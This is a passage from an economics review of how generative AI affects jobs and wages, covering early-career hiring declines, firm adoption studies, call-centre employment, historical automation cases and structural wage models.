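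Another difficulty is that the paths of exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, as Frank and colleagues point out in *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later fall took them below it. The rise in interest rates, the best-known alternative explanation, fits the evidence less well. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. In the newest data, controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

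The pattern is also stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same team's summary of the revision, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. It also reports that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring still point the same way but now depend more on how the calculation is set up. A decline in young people's hiring in exposed American jobs is therefore well documented for ADP's clients, but its size in the whole economy and how much of it is due to AI are both uncertain.

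### Junior posts at firms that adopt AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not any employer uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. They used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 made up under 4 per cent of the sample but about 16 per cent of its employment.

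Junior employment followed the same path in both groups until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopting firms, by about 9 per cent relative to the others after six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing along its earlier trend. In the version of May 2026, Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter:

(change in juniors − change in seniors at adopters) − (change in juniors − change in seniors at non-adopters)

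Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm cancels out anything that affects both groups alike, such as a lost contract. This comparison also gives a relative fall in junior employment of about 9 per cent, mostly because hiring slowed. Juniors at adopting firms were less likely to leave than before and slightly more likely to be promoted.

Hosseini and Lichtinger explain why firms that adopt AI want fewer beginners, even though the experiments found that AI helps beginners most. They split the change in junior labour into three parts. In a hypothetical law firm, for example, juniors spend 100 hours a week checking documents and 100 hours drafting. AI takes over all the checking, which removes 100 hours (the displacement effect). It also makes juniors 25 per cent faster at drafting, so the same drafts take 80 hours instead of 100 (the productivity effect). With AI's help, juniors also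 take over some work from seniors, which adds 20 hours (the reallocation effect). The firm now needs 100 junior hours a week instead of 200.

An experiment on drafting would correctly find that juniors gained 25 per cent and, if seniors gained less, that AI narrowed the output gap, even though half the junior work had disappeared. That loss of work depends on the firm's output staying fixed. If cheaper drafting brought in twice as many clients, the firm would still need its juniors. In job adverts, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks exposed to AI became rarer in junior posts at firms that adopted AI, but they saw little sign of senior tasks moving the other way.

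Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm whose staff all use chatbots as a non-adopter if it did no special recruitment, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. A more serious problem is that firms choose whether to adopt. Adopters are larger and different in other ways, and they might have cut junior hiring anyway after the boom of 2021. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the decline remains when they compare firms within an industry, and that junior employment at adopters does not respond unusually to interest-rate surprises. It is still puzzling that the decline began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much. They suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do later. If so, and if employers expected too much, some of the hiring could come back.

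### Why Denmark looks different

Denmark has had a similar decline in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations. But when Humlum and Vestergaard split workplaces by whether the employer encouraged chatbot use, they found the same trend in both groups. The two groups also did not differ in total hours, job creation or destruction, or what happened to people already employed there in 2022.

Early-career workers held about 8 per cent of jobs in these occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points in just over two years. The estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Since about 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged it, adoption can explain at most 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

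This conflicts with the American result for adopting firms, and several differences between the studies could account for it. A Danish workplace counts as treated if the employer encourages chatbot use, a much weaker step than recruiting a specialist to rebuild the firm's processes. Even in the Danish comparison group, where employers did nothing, 41 per cent of workers had used chatbots. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before firms had the far more capable agents of 2026. Swedish evidence is closer to the American result. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), as reported by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that employment of Swedes aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer.

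The Danish and American comparisons of firms also miss any market effect that is the same for adopters and non-adopters. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 juniors, half of them at firms that adopt AI. If every employer reads that AI will soon do junior work and cuts junior posts by 9 per cent, 90 posts disappear because of AI, but the comparison finds no effect of adoption.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also overstate the fall in employment. If each group starts with 500 junior workers, and adopters cut 45 junior jobs while non-adopters hire 30 of the people who would have filled them, junior employment falls by 9 per cent among adopters and rises by 6 per cent among non-adopters. A researcher comparing the two groups would report a gap of 15 percentage points, but junior employment in the industry has fallen by only 1.5 per cent.

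Humlum and Vestergaard use a model of the market to argue that adopters can affect non-adopters only by changing their own hiring or pay, and that adopters changed neither. They also point out that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 per cent of the country's hours and earnings. The model deals well with effects that spread from adopters, such as lost customers. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that it deals less well with employers who stop hiring in anticipation of AI, since those employers may not have adopted it. Almost all non-users said that AI had not affected their pay, but the survey covered only people with jobs, so it would have missed anyone left without work because a junior post no longer existed.

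Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the same issues as reasons to be careful with studies of adopters. Comparisons by exposure don't require knowing who adopted, and they capture anticipation if it affects exposed jobs more. But they too measure only a difference between groups, here exposed and less exposed occupations. If young people who cannot find office work take less exposed jobs instead, employment in those jobs rises and the measured gap exceeds the number of jobs lost.

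### Customer support beyond the experiment

Customer support allows a direct comparison between an experiment and the market for the same job. In the customer-support study, the assistant raised output by 15 per cent and seemed to cut the share of new agents who left in a given period from 25 to about 15 per cent. Both changes benefit beginners who already have the job.

Suppose both figures apply to every agent in a centre of 100 with a steady workload. Without the assistant, 25 agents leave and the centre hires 25. With it, the work needs only 87 agents. Since 15 leave and 85 remain, the centre hires 2. No agent has lost a job, and the output gap between agents has narrowed, but hiring has almost stopped. In the next period, about 13 of the 87 leave and the centre replaces them, which is about half as many hires as before. This simple calculation is not evidence about real centres, but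 it shows that the American pattern of fewer hires and fewer departures can arise without mass replacement of workers.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by Revelio Labs, the firm that supplied Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, reports that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after never doing so between 2009 and 2024. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

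Revelio Labs also found that, of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to another job, only 10.8 per cent reached technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product) or software and data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. These moves widen the pay gap among people who once did the same work. But some people always leave call centres, and we cannot tell from these figures how many of the moves AI caused.

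In the United States, the number of older customer service representatives held fairly steady or grew, unlike the number of the youngest, according to ADP figures plotted by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In the experiment, beginners gained the most, but employers now hire fewer of them.

Evidence from the Philippines seems to point the opposite way. In a Straits Times opinion article, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, nearly 4 per cent, to reach 1.68 million. This total includes back-office work as well as calls, so it does not cover quite the same industry that Revelio Labs measured.

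Both trends can be true at once, because AI may help work to move between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language is less of a barrier. Automatic translation of eBay listings had earlier raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. A firm that once needed native speakers of American English might now manage with Filipino agents and a good AI assistant. AI would then lower demand for support workers in one country and raise it in another. The effect on wage inequality within each country would depend on how support work pays relative to other jobs there, and in Manila it is a fairly good job.

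Punongbayan warns that employment growth does not prove that AI has displaced nobody. Firms can cut some posts while adding others, and employment might have grown faster without AI. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though the first target may have been too ambitious, and American plans to discourage offshoring may also be holding back hiring.

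### Robots and telephone exchanges

AI is too recent for anyone to have followed its effects on careers for long. Economists have studied two older technologies over longer periods, and in both cases they could distinguish people who already held the job from those who came later.

Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied German regions and workers between 1994 and 2014. They estimated how many robots each region received from its mix of industries, since carmakers, for instance, installed far more robots than most other manufacturers. More exposed regions lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs to offset the loss. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 in total.

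Most people already working in manufacturing did not lose their jobs. Robots made them more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a different and better job at the same plant. The losses came from factories creating fewer jobs for young people, some of whom responded by going to university instead of taking vocational training. Greater job security did not always bring higher pay. In the earlier version of the study, medium-skilled machine operators lost earnings while managers gained.

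When the American telephone industry automated its switchboards, the operators already in the job did worst. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 1920 to 1940, when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the country's network. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare converted cities with those not yet converted.

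Converting a city's telephone exchanges to mechanical switching eliminated most operators' jobs there. Using linked census records, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade later former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who came of age after the conversion were as likely to be employed as those before them. Many became secretaries, and others took service jobs that paid less.

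One plausible reason incumbent workers fared better in Germany than in America is that a car plant with new robots still had other work to offer and knew its staff, whereas a telephone exchange without switchboards needed few of its operators for anything else. So far, the fall in hiring of young workers in American jobs exposed to AI looks more like the German case. If AI agents come to handle whole support conversations, call centres could become more like telephone exchanges, and their experienced staff would then be at greater risk than the customer-support study suggests.

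In both countries, newcomers fared better than one would expect from the number of jobs lost, because other work was growing. Mechanical switching did not affect typing and filing, so a young woman who could no longer become a telephone operator could become a secretary. Language models can do part of both support work and secretarial work, so a young person who cannot find a job in either has fewer alternatives.

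## Changes in the tasks that make up a job

Someone who keeps the same job can still end up doing different work. Suppose a chat assistant saves a support agent half an hour a day. The agent may spend that time on awkward cases without asking anybody. The manager may move billing questions from some agents to others, or ask everyone to check the assistant's answers. Over several years, support centres everywhere may come to expect different work from agents, until job adverts, training courses and pay scales describe a different occupation, without any single person or firm having decided on the change.

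An experiment that gives a tool to individuals could in principle detect what agents do with the half hour, as long as the researchers record how people spend their time. It can detect an employer's changes only if they affect people with and without the tool differently, so it misses new duties that a manager gives to the whole team. If the manager instead moves work from one group to the other, the comparison overstates the change. Suppose two agents each spend ten hours a week on billing, and the one with the assistant takes over two of the other's hours. The gap between them is then four hours, although the team still spends twenty hours on billing. The experiment cannot detect a change in the whole occupation, because no comparison group would still be doing the old job.

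### An office assistant in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studies Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs that office workers use for email, video meetings and documents. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, and a lottery gave half of them Copilot for six months. The researchers had unusually detailed records of how people spent their time, because Microsoft's software logged when they opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, though not what they wrote.

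Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2025, Dillon and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the workers with a licence used Copilot in the second half of the trial, and that these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside regular hours.

The May 2025 version gives a larger figure, 3.6 hours, for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Workers with a licence saved 1.3 hours on average, including those who never used it. The lottery raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 is 3.6. This assumes that the whole saving came from regular users. Someone who used Copilot in two weeks out of five probably saved some time too, so 3.6 hours is likely too high, and the newer estimate is safer to quote.

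Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the number or mix of workers' tasks. People with Copilot replied to about as many emails as before, spent as long in meetings and finished as many documents. The May version's estimates rule out an average change in meeting time of more than about ten minutes a week. The estimates are less precise for Word, which fewer than half of the participants used regularly. Average time in Word could have changed by anything from a five-minute decrease to an eighteen-minute increase, on a base of about a hundred minutes.

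However, the logs cover only part of what people do. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. An analyst who spent those hours on a new kind of work for clients, by telephone or in a spreadsheet, would look the same in these data as one who did more of the old work. The trial shows that people did not start writing more documents or sitting in more meetings, but their jobs may have changed in ways the logs don't record.

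The Copilot experiment was also unlikely to show employers reorganising work. At the time, Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, enough for only a small fraction of its staff. The typical worker with Copilot had one close colleague who also had it. People can change how they read their own email, but they need others to agree before they can shorten a weekly meeting, and they need a manager to assign them more reports.

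Dillon and colleagues think this need for coordination explains why email changed and meetings did not. The alternative is that people found new uses for meetings as fast as Copilot made them more efficient, so the total stayed level. They favour coordination because the changes they found were mostly ones a worker can make alone. For example, workers with Copilot arrived late to or left early from slightly more meetings, perhaps because they could read the summary. They also found no clear change in the time spent in recurring meetings.

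To test the idea further, they compared workers who had many colleagues with Copilot licences to workers who had few. The two groups did not differ significantly, but even in the first group only 37 per cent of close colleagues had a licence. A team is unlikely to redesign its work around a tool that nearly two-thirds of its members lack.

Copilot use varied more with the firm than with any other measured factor. In the firm that used Copilot least, the average licence holder opened it in 6 per cent of weeks, compared with 75 per cent in the firm that used it most. The firm accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in use between workers, while workers' earlier use of email, meetings and documents accounts for about 12 per cent. Training and management are the most likely reasons for the differences between firms, but the lottery did not vary either of them, because it compared colleagues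 within a firm.

In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and two other co-authors found as many firms where Copilot significantly reduced meeting time as firms where it significantly increased it. Some of these results must be due to chance, since about three in a group of sixty firms would pass the usual significance test even if Copilot had no effect. But if some are real, the average of zero hides increases at some firms and decreases at others.

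The null result is therefore good evidence that giving licences to scattered individuals for six months does not lead to new job descriptions. It is much weaker evidence about firms where everyone has the tool. In the Danish survey, workers whose employers had a chatbot policy were about twice as likely to report entirely new tasks, which suggests that employers have considerable influence on whether new tasks appear.

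### Developers who assign their own work

People who can choose what to work on changed more. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Distributed Work*, studied maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Maintainers write code, but they also have to answer users' questions, sort through bug reports and review other people's contributions. Many would rather spend their time on the code.

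GitHub, the site where most of this work takes place, launched an AI coding assistant called GitHub Copilot in June 2022. (It is a different product from the office assistant.) Most people had to pay $10 a month after a trial period, but GitHub gave it free to maintainers of leading projects, whom it chose using an internal ranking that outsiders could not see. Projects just inside and just outside the cut-off are probably much alike, and a maintainer who does not know the ranking cannot deliberately move a project across it. For maintainers near the cut-off, comparing those on either side, a method known as regression discontinuity, is therefore like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. The results are less informative about maintainers whose projects rank far from the cut-off.

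The data cover 187,489 developers week by week from July 2022 to July 2024. Developers who qualified for free access shifted towards coding and away from project management. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that coding's share of their activity rose by 5.4 per cent and project management's share fell by 10 per cent. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports a 24.9 per cent fall in project management from the same research, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size. The shift appeared in the first year and then held steady.

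Hoffmann and colleagues, however, count recorded actions, such as uploading a change to the code, and not hours. Suppose a developer makes 40 code uploads and 40 replies to users in a week, and Copilot then lets the developer make 50 uploads in the same time. Coding's share of the actions rises from 50 to 56 per cent, although the developer spends as many hours on each task as before. Part of the measured shift could arise in this way.

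Other results suggest that the work also changed. The fall in project management came mainly from less problem-solving with other people, and developers worked alone more. Those with free access also took part in about 15 more new projects than those without it, and their exposure to new programming languages rose by about 22 per cent, which faster typing alone would not explain.

Less able developers, identified by measures such as the variety of their contributions and the interest other people took in their work, shifted further towards coding than abler ones did. This does not establish another case of AI helping weaker workers most, because a larger change in how people divide their effort need not bring a larger gain in what they produce. A project may also suffer if its maintainers stop answering questions.

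Open-source maintainers differ from the office workers in the Microsoft trial in ways that could explain the different results. Maintainers choose their own duties, they had two years instead of six months, and the tool helped with the core of their work, whereas email is mostly something people have to get through before they can do their main work. Maintainers' freedom also limits how far the result applies to firms. A maintainer can leave a question unanswered, but in a company somebody else would usually have to answer it, so duties would move between people without changing much in total.

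A market-style effect can also arise here. If developers ask Copilot instead of each other, maintainers without free access also receive fewer questions. Project management would then fall on both sides of the cut-off, and the comparison would miss the decline they share.

### How much occupations have changed before

The tasks within occupations have changed a great deal over decades. Freund and Mann illustrate this with James Bessen's study of weaving at a nineteenth-century textile company in Massachusetts. Of the 17 tasks that weavers did at one time or another, a handloom weaver did 14. A weaver using an early power loom in about 1820 did 11, and by 1883 a weaver did 9, two of them less often than before. Many people still worked as weavers, but they now watched over several looms and fixed problems. When computer-controlled tools arrived in the late twentieth century, machinists similarly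 spent less time positioning tools and more time programming and correcting the machines.

Two systematic studies suggest that these cases are typical. Spitz-Oener (2006) used surveys in which workers described their tasks, and Atalay and colleagues (2020) used the text of job advertisements. According to Freund and Mann's summary, both found that the long shift from routine tasks to analytical and social ones happened mostly within occupations, and less through some occupations growing at the expense of others.

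An invented example shows how researchers separate changes in the tasks within occupations from changes in the share of people in each occupation. Suppose clerks make up 60 per cent of a workforce and spend 70 per cent of their time on routine tasks, while advisers make up the other 40 per cent and spend 20 per cent of their time on them. Routine tasks then take up half of all working time. Some decades later, each group is half of the workforce, clerks spend 40 per cent of their time on routine tasks and advisers 10 per cent, so routine tasks take up 25 per cent of all working time. If only the sizes of the two groups had changed, that figure would have fallen to 45 per cent. The shift from clerks to advisers therefore accounts for 5 points of the 25-point fall, and changes within the two occupations account for the other 20.

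The split between changes within occupations and changes between them depends on how finely the researcher divides occupations. If statisticians had counted data-entry clerks and claims clerks separately, and the first group had shrunk, part of the change "within" clerical work would count as a change between occupations. Even so, a forecast that holds each occupation's tasks fixed, or an experiment that gives everyone the same memo to write, leaves out the larger part of the historical change in these studies.

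It is less clear whether AI has changed whole occupations yet. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, reports that about half of American workers were using AI in January 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as widespread but shallow. People use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. For now, two people with the same job title may therefore be doing different work, and pay data on whole occupations don't separate them.

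### What a new mix of tasks does to pay

Because the wage effects of such changes may take years to appear, Freund and Mann work them out with a model. The logarithm of a worker's wage in an occupation is

w = μ + Σ A_τ·s_τ + ε

where A_τ is the share of working time that task τ takes, s_τ is the logarithm of the worker's skill at it, and the sum runs over all the tasks that people still do. μ stands for whatever affects everyone in the occupation, including the price of its output and the productivity of its machines, and ε is a random shock. Two people in the same occupation therefore earn different wages because they are good at different things, and the occupation's task weights determine how much each of those things counts.

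Their example is an occupation with five possible tasks and weights of 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. A machine takes over the first task. The weights on the others add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the new weights of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Workers spread the freed time over their remaining tasks in the old proportions, and a task that was never part of the job stays out of it. The wage then changes by

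Δw = Δμ + 0.2 × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

with the average taken at the new weights. The number 0.2 is the occupation's exposure, the share of the job that the machine took over. The bracket is the worker's own.

If a worker is about 2.7 times as productive (one log unit better) at the automated task as at the rest of the job, and nothing else changes, their log wage falls by 0.2 × 1, which lowers the wage by 18 per cent. A worker who is one log unit worse at the automated task than at the rest gains 22 per cent. These skill gaps are very large, given that the standard deviation of log wages in Freund and Mann's American data is 0.6. If the machine takes over only half of the task, the effects are roughly half as large.

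Automating a task can increase pay inequality within an occupation even when an experiment on that task shows a smaller gap in output between workers. Suppose that this occupation is the law and that the first task is reviewing documents. One lawyer has a log skill of 1 in reviewing documents and 0 in everything else. Another has 0 in reviewing documents and 0.25 in everything else. At the old task weights, each has an overall log skill of 0.2, so they earn the same. If both reviewed a document in an experiment, with a machine good enough to do it alone, the gap in their output would disappear. But once document review is no longer part of the job, the first lawyer's pay falls by 18 per cent and the second's rises by 5 per cent, so the second earns 28 per cent more than the first.

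This happens only because occupations bundle tasks. If every occupation consisted of one task, the formula would give the same percentage change to everyone who stayed in it. Freund and Mann measure these bundles but don't explain why employers create them. They have a language model estimate how people in each occupation divide their time, and check the estimates against official American task ratings and a German survey. Only 2 per cent of occupations have a single task that takes up more than half of the time.

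A more serious limitation is that existing tasks can shrink or grow, but no new ones can appear. In Danish workplaces, a good part of the new work connected with AI was checking its output. A lawyer who reviews documents well may also be good at catching a machine's mistakes in them, and would then lose less than 18 per cent.

### Fixed and adjusting prices

In the 2025 version of their model, Freund and Mann held the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of the task mix. This assumes that customers will buy any amount at the going price. The model is partial equilibrium in this respect, but its workers can change occupation, unlike people in a fixed-workforce experiment.

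They then assumed that language models automate a fraction of each task, based on published ratings of what the models can do. Most of the automated work is information processing, which is common in office and administrative jobs. People who had chosen these jobs because they were good with records lost their advantage, and often left and took large pay cuts. People in the same jobs who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stayed and gained. People who had avoided these jobs because they were poor at the paperwork could now enter them, and they gained the most.

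Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but mainly because different people now held the jobs. Among people who already held these jobs, those with more exposure did worse. This is due to selection, since people tend to choose jobs that reward what they do well. A job that consists largely of handling records attracts people who are good at it, and they have the most to lose when a machine does it.

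By 2026, Freund and Mann had turned this into a general equilibrium model, in which the price of each occupation's output depends on how much is produced. When automation makes bookkeeping cheaper to produce, its price falls and customers buy more of it. They set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 2, following earlier estimates.

When the price falls, wages fall by a larger percentage. The firm's machines cost as much to rent as before, so the whole loss falls on the workers, and the wage formula therefore divides the logarithm of the price by the share of the work that people still do. If people used to do all of the work and now do 80 per cent of it, an 8 per cent fall in the price lowers its logarithm by 0.083, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 0.104, which means wages fall by about 10 per cent. In the law example, leaving out any other effect on the occupation as a whole,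 the first lawyer's loss grows from 18 to 26 per cent and the second lawyer's gain of 5 per cent becomes a loss of 5 per cent. The second still earns 28 per cent more than the first because the lower price reduces both wages by the same proportion.

When prices adjust, moderate exposure to automation raises wages on average, while high exposure lowers them. Moderately exposed workers can concentrate on what they do best, while highly exposed workers lose the tasks they do best. This pattern disappears when Freund and Mann hold task weights fixed, so that machines still take over tasks but the mix of remaining work doesn't change.

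Recomposition also changes who gains. In the full model, low earners gain more than high earners, so wage inequality across the workforce falls slightly. The average change at any point on the wage scale is at most about 3 per cent. With recomposition switched off, low earners no longer gain more than high earners, and average pay does not rise. Low earners gain more in the full model because AI reduces the reward for analytical skill, which high earners have more of, and raises the reward for social skill and skilled manual work. Freund and Mann do not generalise this result to all automation, since the effect on inequality depends on which tasks the machines take over.

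Inequality can narrow slightly across the workforce while colleagues fare very differently. In the June 2026 presentation of the model, the biggest gains and the biggest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations, whereas in the 2025 version the biggest losses were among people who left. The later calculation removes the effect of moves that people make for reasons other than pay, which may explain part of the difference. Many of those who stay and lose are stuck because the other occupations they would choose rely on the same skill and have also lost value.

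Confidence in the forecast depends partly on whether the model can reproduce the past. When Freund and Mann use the task weights from before and after 2000, the model reproduces the rise in pay for social skills and the growth of jobs at the top and bottom of the wage scale, both of which other economists have documented. It does less well on differences in pay between occupations, which account for 30 per cent of the variation in wages in the data but only 13 per cent in the model. This is a weakness in a claim about inequality across the workforce, because the gaps between occupations are a large part of what could widen or narrow. The result that recomposition can change which workers gain is more secure than the forecast of a mild narrowing in inequality, which also depends on the chosen automation scenario.

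### Removing the hard part or the easy part

Freund and Mann treat skills as a set of separate strengths, with no overall ranking of workers. Autor and Thompson instead rank workers by expertise, which acts as a barrier to entry, so the effect of automating a task depends on whether it was one of the harder or easier tasks in the occupation.

If a machine takes over the hard part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment tends to rise and the wage tends to fall. If it takes over the easy part, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify, employment falls and the wage rises. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in American occupations over about four decades. For example, computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous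 and worse paid.

This also explains why jobs full of routine tasks often lost workers while the wages of those who remained went up, which puzzled economists who expected automation to reduce pay and employment together. In many of these jobs, the routine tasks had been easier than the rest of the work.

The same task can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. Drafting a standard letter is probably one of a lawyer's simpler tasks and one of a receptionist's harder ones. If an experiment gave both the same drafting tool, the receptionist might improve more. But if the tool took over drafting entirely, Autor and Thompson's model would predict higher pay and fewer posts for lawyers, and lower pay and more applicants for reception work. The pay gap between the two occupations would then grow, even though the gap in their letter-writing output had closed.

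The fall in hiring of young Americans for exposed jobs fits half of the model's prediction. Employers may be automating the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones to people, which would reduce the number of jobs a beginner can fill. The model would then also predict rising pay for those who are hired, but the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show little difference in base pay so far. Pay may respond more slowly than hiring. It is also possible that employers are hiring fewer beginners for reasons that have little to do with the content of the job, such as uncertainty about what AI will be able to do next year.

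## Models that add the missing adjustments

Economists use structural models to work out where wages will settle once workers, employers and customers have all adjusted, which may take decades. Payroll records of hiring and surveys of what people do at work don't show this. A *structural model* is a set of equations for the decisions people make, such as whether to leave nursing for a better-paid job, or how much more legal work clients would order if lawyers cost less.

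The economist first assumes what each decision depends on. For example, workers might pick the job with the best mix of pay and prospects, and customers might buy less of a product when its price rises. The economist then uses data on past behaviour to estimate how strongly people respond, changes the technology in the equations, and solves for the wages and prices at which supply matches demand in every market. To find these wages and prices, a computer starts with a trial price for each occupation's output, works out which job each simulated worker would choose and how much each occupation would then produce, and raises the price of any output in short supply. It repeats these steps until supply matches demand.

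The market of 100 workers in which free entry drove the price down to 0.77 was a small model of this kind. It assumed free entry and used an invented demand elasticity. A full model has many occupations and estimates how readily people move between them.

A model can estimate what would happen in a situation that nobody has observed, such as every firm in a country using AI. Unlike an experiment, which can measure what a tool does without any theory of why, a model relies on assumptions about how people respond. If those assumptions are wrong, its estimates will be wrong even if the data are good.

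### Task displacement and ripple effects

Many recent models build on *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2022), which explains changes in pay through the tasks that groups of workers lose. Each group, such as men without a high school diploma, does the tasks in which it has an advantage over other groups. Automation moves some of those tasks to machines, which lowers demand for the group's work. The share of its tasks that a group loses is its *task displacement*. But automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and firms need more of the tasks that people still do.

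A simple regression can link displacement to pay:

Δw = c − 1.2 × d + ε

Here Δw is the percentage change in a group's wage, d is the percentage of its tasks that it lost, c is the same for every group, and ε is everything else. The 1.2 corresponds to Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that relative wages fell 12 per cent for every 10 per cent of tasks lost.

The regression leaves out ripple effects and general gains in productivity. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, machinists and drivers, and automating machinists' tasks would by itself cut their wages by 10 per cent. Some machinists then become drivers, so machinists' wages fall by only 7 per cent, but drivers' wages fall by 3 per cent. Cheaper machined parts also raise everybody's real wage by 4 per cent, so machinists end up about 3 per cent worse off and drivers 1 per cent better off.

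Comparing the two groups gives the correct gap of 4 percentage points, but it shows neither the general gain nor the drivers' loss. To calculate the full effect, a model has to add both to the direct loss, which requires an estimate of how readily each group competes for the other groups' work.

### Three numbers that decide relative pay

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, estimate how readily people change occupation. They also drop the assumption, common in earlier models, that a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker in the tasks it can do. In the simplest version of their model, if a technology makes one occupation's work cheaper relative to another's, then

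change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1) × change in relative cost

with both changes in logarithms. The formula contains three elasticities:

- σ (sigma) measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation.
- ψ (psi) measures how readily customers switch towards an occupation's output when it gets cheaper.
- κ (kappa) measures how readily workers move between occupations.

If σ is larger than ψ, firms replace workers faster than customer demand creates new work, and the occupation's relative wage falls. If ψ is larger, the relative wage rises, and if the two are equal, it stays the same. κ affects only the size of the change. When workers can easily change occupations, a small difference in pay is enough to make them leave, so large differences cannot last.

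Carpena and Galle illustrate the model with σ = 1.95, ψ = 1.34 and κ = 2.9. If AI makes bookkeeping 10 per cent cheaper relative to plumbing, bookkeepers' relative pay falls by 1.7 per cent. If bookkeepers were almost unable to change occupation (κ close to 1), their relative pay would fall by 3.2 per cent. If κ were 2.9 but ψ were 3, customers would order so much more bookkeeping that bookkeepers' relative pay would rise by 2.9 per cent.

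To estimate how easily workers switch jobs, Carpena and Galle divided American private-sector workers into 270 groups by sex, education, age and region, and compared the groups' jobs and earnings in 2000 and 2007. When the occupations that a group usually works in shrink nationally, its members have to spread into occupations where few of them worked before. The more their earnings fall as they spread out, the less easily they switch. Carpena and Galle predicted this spreading from each group's job mix in 2000 and the national growth of each occupation, so that changes in a group's own talents would not distort the result.

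Workers moved more easily among routine occupations, or among non-routine ones, than between the two kinds, with an elasticity of 5.3 within each kind and 3.4 between them. The elasticity between the two kinds also fell with age, from 5.4 for the youngest third of workers to 1.4 for the oldest. These estimates are imprecise. The within-kind elasticity has a standard error of 3.1, and the predictions are weak for some age groups.

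When the model is applied to language models, real wages rise in all nine broad occupations, but least for administrative staff and scientific technicians. Ripple effects are large, so AI changes where people work more than it changes relative pay. In a version that also allows for unemployment and changes in hours, real income grows by 8.7 per cent, about half of it from more people working and from longer hours. People who did not finish high school gain the most, and the extra pay that education brings shrinks modestly.

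Carpena and Galle did not estimate any of the elasticities from the effects of AI because it was too new. The forecast therefore assumes that people will move between jobs as they did in the 2000s. That is a strong assumption if AI affects many office occupations at once, because the jobs that displaced workers would normally move to might then be shrinking too.

### Workers who learn on the job

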